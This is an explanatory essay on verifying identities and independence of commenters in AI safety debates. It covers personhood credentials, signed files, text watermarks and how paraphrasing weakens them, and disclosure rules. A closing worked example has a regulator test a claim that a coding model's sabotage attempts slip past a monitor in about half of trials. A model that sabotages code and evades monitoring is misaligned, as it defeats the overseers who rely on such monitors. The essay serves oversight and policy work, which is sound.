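A personhood credential is a digital token that proves its holder is a real human who has only one such token. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the person exists and has not enrolled before. The person's phone then stores the credential. When a website requires proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also generates a pseudonym that works only on that website. The website can therefore recognise a returning visitor, but two websites cannot tell whether they have the same visitor by comparing pseudonyms.

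An agency that required such a credential could limit each person to one comment without learning anyone's name. This would have stopped the student who flooded the FCC with comments under made-up names, but not the campaign website that drafted a letter against Antell's own views, because a real person would have sent that letter. People could also sell or lend their credentials.

The privacy that makes the scheme attractive is also a weakness for expert commentary. A lobbyist could use their own genuine credential and sign the comment as a nonexistent professor. The credential would show the agency that a unique human had sent the comment, but not whether that person was a professor.

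### Signed files and watermarked text

C2PA is a technical standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, for attaching a history to a digital file. Suppose an evaluator publishes a report on a model as a PDF. The evaluator's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and adds statements about who made the file, when, and with which program. It signs the package with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the evaluator. A reader's software can then check the signature and recompute the hash, which will no longer match the original if anyone has changed even one digit in the report.

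A valid signature on a provenance record shows that whoever held the key made the statements in the record and that nobody has altered the file since. The statements may still be false, because a word processor that records someone typing cannot detect whether they are copying from a chatbot. The record is also lost when someone pastes the text into a web form, as most people who comment on a regulation do.

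Signatures would be most useful for the formal documents that people quote in disputes about AI safety. A policymaker could confirm that a review came from METR and had not changed since METR signed it. A time stamp from an independent service would also show that a warning existed before a certain date. DataCite's registration times exposed the backdated papers on Zenodo in this way. Signatures would not stop a developer from quoting only the one favourable sentence in a signed report.

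A text watermark marks text as written by an LLM. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves before each new word, and the LLM slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves.

A 200-word comment written by a human would have about 100 words in the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million human comments. That is much stronger evidence than most AI-text detectors can provide. But if someone rewrote the comment and removed four-fifths of the excess, the count would fall to 108, and one in seven human comments would score at least that high.

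AI-generated text carries a watermark only if the developer adds one, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out. An agency that checked for watermarks would therefore flag honest people who used a mainstream chatbot to tidy their English, and miss a careful operator who used an open model without a watermark.

### Asking people to declare AI use and funding

Disclosure takes little effort, and it is the only scheme in the table that addresses independence. How much readers learn depends on what the disclosure question asks. A ticked box marked "AI used" could mean a corrected comma or a comment written entirely by a chatbot. The scientist Prachee Avasthi's note on a post criticising arXiv's limit is more useful, because readers can tell from it whose opinions they are reading. Avasthi (2026) explains that the post began as complaints made to Claude, which organised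 them into a draft, and that Avasthi then argued with Claude and revised whatever seemed wrong.

An agency could ask commenters who paid them, who chose the subject, and whether anyone else could change or block the text. These questions would have been useful for METR's reviews of Anthropic, where the answers are public, and for the Bay Area letters, where a reporter had to search lobbying records for the funding.

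Commenters who admit that they used AI may lose readers' trust, and dishonest ones can avoid this by lying. There should therefore be some chance that a declaration about AI use will be checked. An agency could ask a random sample of commenters for drafts and contracts, and treat a false declaration as grounds for ignoring the comment.

### What gets past a verified name

An invented expert would struggle to pass most of the identity checks, because no employer would confirm the job, no account would match the past papers and no passport would carry the name. The expert might pass an email check, and would pass a personhood credential check if a real person lent their credential.

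The simplest way to check whether someone is impersonating an expert is to message the real person at an address found elsewhere. The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* describes how someone submitted a paper by Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student in Jerusalem, to a conference in Moldova. Karlinsky found out only because the organisers sent their acceptance to the university address printed in the paper rather than the one the impostor had used.

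Checking an author's identity after publication is much worse than checking it before. Mohamed Shaaban, an engineer in Taiwan, learned that he had supposedly written an article when the journal sent a notice to his real address after publishing it. The journal retracted the article, but his name stays on it, and Shaaban fears that people will see a retraction on his record and not ask why.

A message to the real Caroline Williams would also have exposed the impostor who sold a story to *Science*. When the impostor approached *Nature*, two experienced editors became suspicious only after several rounds of emails, even though one of them knew Williams (Cutts, 2026, *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*).

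A real expert who signs AI-generated text without reading it still passes every identity check. A watermark might reveal that an LLM generated the text, but not whether the expert thought about it. A short conversation is a better test of that, because someone who worked through the argument can usually explain why they rejected the obvious alternatives.

A real expert with a secret client can still pass an identity check. Verification may even help the client if readers take a "verified" badge to mean that the expert is independent.

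The earlier example gives a rough estimate of how much identity checks can help. If synthetic endorsements appear for 20% of claims, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Suppose half of the synthetic endorsements come from invented or impersonated experts and half from real experts who sign without reading. Perfect identity checks would cut the 20% to 10% and raise the ratio to about 3.4. A reader who started at 50% confidence in a claim could then be 77% confident after seeing it endorsed, up from 71%. With no synthetic endorsements at all, the reader could be 86% confident.

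### Costs to privacy, critics and newcomers

Stronger checks collect more sensitive information. A passport scan can help a thief open a bank account. The personhood scheme World ID uses iris scans to find duplicates, and people can't replace their irises if a scan leaks. The STM report warns that demanding too much would drive many researchers away, and that some might move to the journals that asked for least.

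Retaliation is a more serious danger for some of the people whose comments matter most. Reviewers can criticise a powerful colleague's paper because the colleague does not know who they are. The leak of ICLR reviewers' names led to harassment and offers of bribes. An employee who tells a regulator that their company is hiding a bad test result could lose their job.

The usual proposal is to verify people's identities without publishing them. A trusted body would privately check a person's identity, job and interests, and the public would see only a description such as "an employee of a company that develops advanced models". This would stop most invented whistleblowers without exposing real ones. Peer review already uses this approach, as did the open letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed in February 2026.

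When a body checks a commenter's identity but keeps the name private, readers have to trust that body, and its files become a target for hackers and courts. It could delete the names after checking them, but then nobody could trace a person who turned out to have lied. A compromise is to encrypt each name so that two separate organisations must agree to reveal it. Even that protects people poorly in a small group. If only six employees ran a test, a description of what the whistleblower saw may reveal who the whistleblower is.

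Private verification also makes a commenter's independence harder to judge, since readers can't look up an anonymous person's clients. The verifying body could ask about financial interests and publish the answer in general terms, for instance that the commenter owns shares in a competitor.

Many identity checks require things that newcomers and people without institutions lack. Shah and colleagues found that a surprising number of suitable reviewers have no institutional email address. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer to review for a conference, five are impostors, and a tenth of the honest volunteers have no such address. Requiring one would exclude about 100 honest volunteers to stop at most five impostors, who could still get in with an alias.

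arXiv's rules are strict in a similar way. Mathematicians can receive automatic endorsement only if they have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted and also have an institutional address, as *Math Endorsement* explains. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation, to which arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account of a dispute, but it shows what a rule with no alternative route can do.

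Cutts expects the Williams fraud to affect journalism in a similar way, as nervous editors rely on writers they already know. AI safety could suffer more than most fields because it has many newcomers and outsiders. An outsider may also be more willing to criticise a company that employs or funds many of the insiders.

Lloyd argues that these people need equally good ways to prove themselves, to avoid "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem". A video call, a reference from a colleague or a passport check could each replace a university address. If a commenter has only the work to show, an agency can look at the data.

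### Checking one comment on a safety test

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to accept a developer's claim that its monitoring software catches 95% of a coding model's attempts at sabotage. A four-page comment arrives from someone who signs as a senior researcher at a university. The commenter tried 60 acts of sabotage with the public version of the model, and the monitor missed 31 of them. The regulator's staff could run the following checks, starting with the easiest.

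1. **Check the sums and references.** Missing 31 of 60 is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 64%, so the result conflicts with the developer's 5% even though the sample is small. Staff should also look up the papers that the comment cites and see whether they support it.
2. **Write to the researcher** at an address taken from a published paper or the university's staff page, and ask whether they sent the comment. If there is no reply, telephone the department on its public number.
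3. **Ask for a declaration** of who paid for the work, who designed and ran the trials, and what an AI contributed.
4. **Ask for the data**, including the 60 attempts, the monitor's settings and its output, and have a technical member of staff discuss them with the researcher on a call.
5. **Repeat 20 of the 60 attempts**, chosen at random by the regulator.

The list omits an AI-text detector because a good specialist may have had help with the writing, and a positive result would not change any of these steps.

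The last step provides by far the strongest evidence. If the monitor misses half of attempts like these, it has a more than 99% chance of missing at least five out of 20. If it misses only 5%, that chance is about 1 in 390. Five or more misses would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 400, compared with 6 for an expert's endorsement in the earlier example. The result would be just as informative if a chatbot had written the comment or the researcher did not exist.

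The regulator still needs the earlier steps, because it can't repeat every commenter's experiment. If the researcher denies sending the comment, staff should stop treating it as expert opinion, but they may still want to run the test if the comment included the data. If the sender is an anonymous employee, staff can skip the second step and avoid contacting the sender's employer.

After all five steps, the regulator still would not know whether the researcher was hiding a payment from a competitor or had signed someone else's analysis. The public version of the model might behave differently from the one inside the company. The researcher might also have selected the 60 attempts. If the researcher had made 600 attempts, of which the monitor missed 31, and sent the regulator those 31 with 29 of the others, the repeat would match the comment even though the developer's 95% figure was correct.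 To rule that out, the regulator would need someone else to write new attempts.
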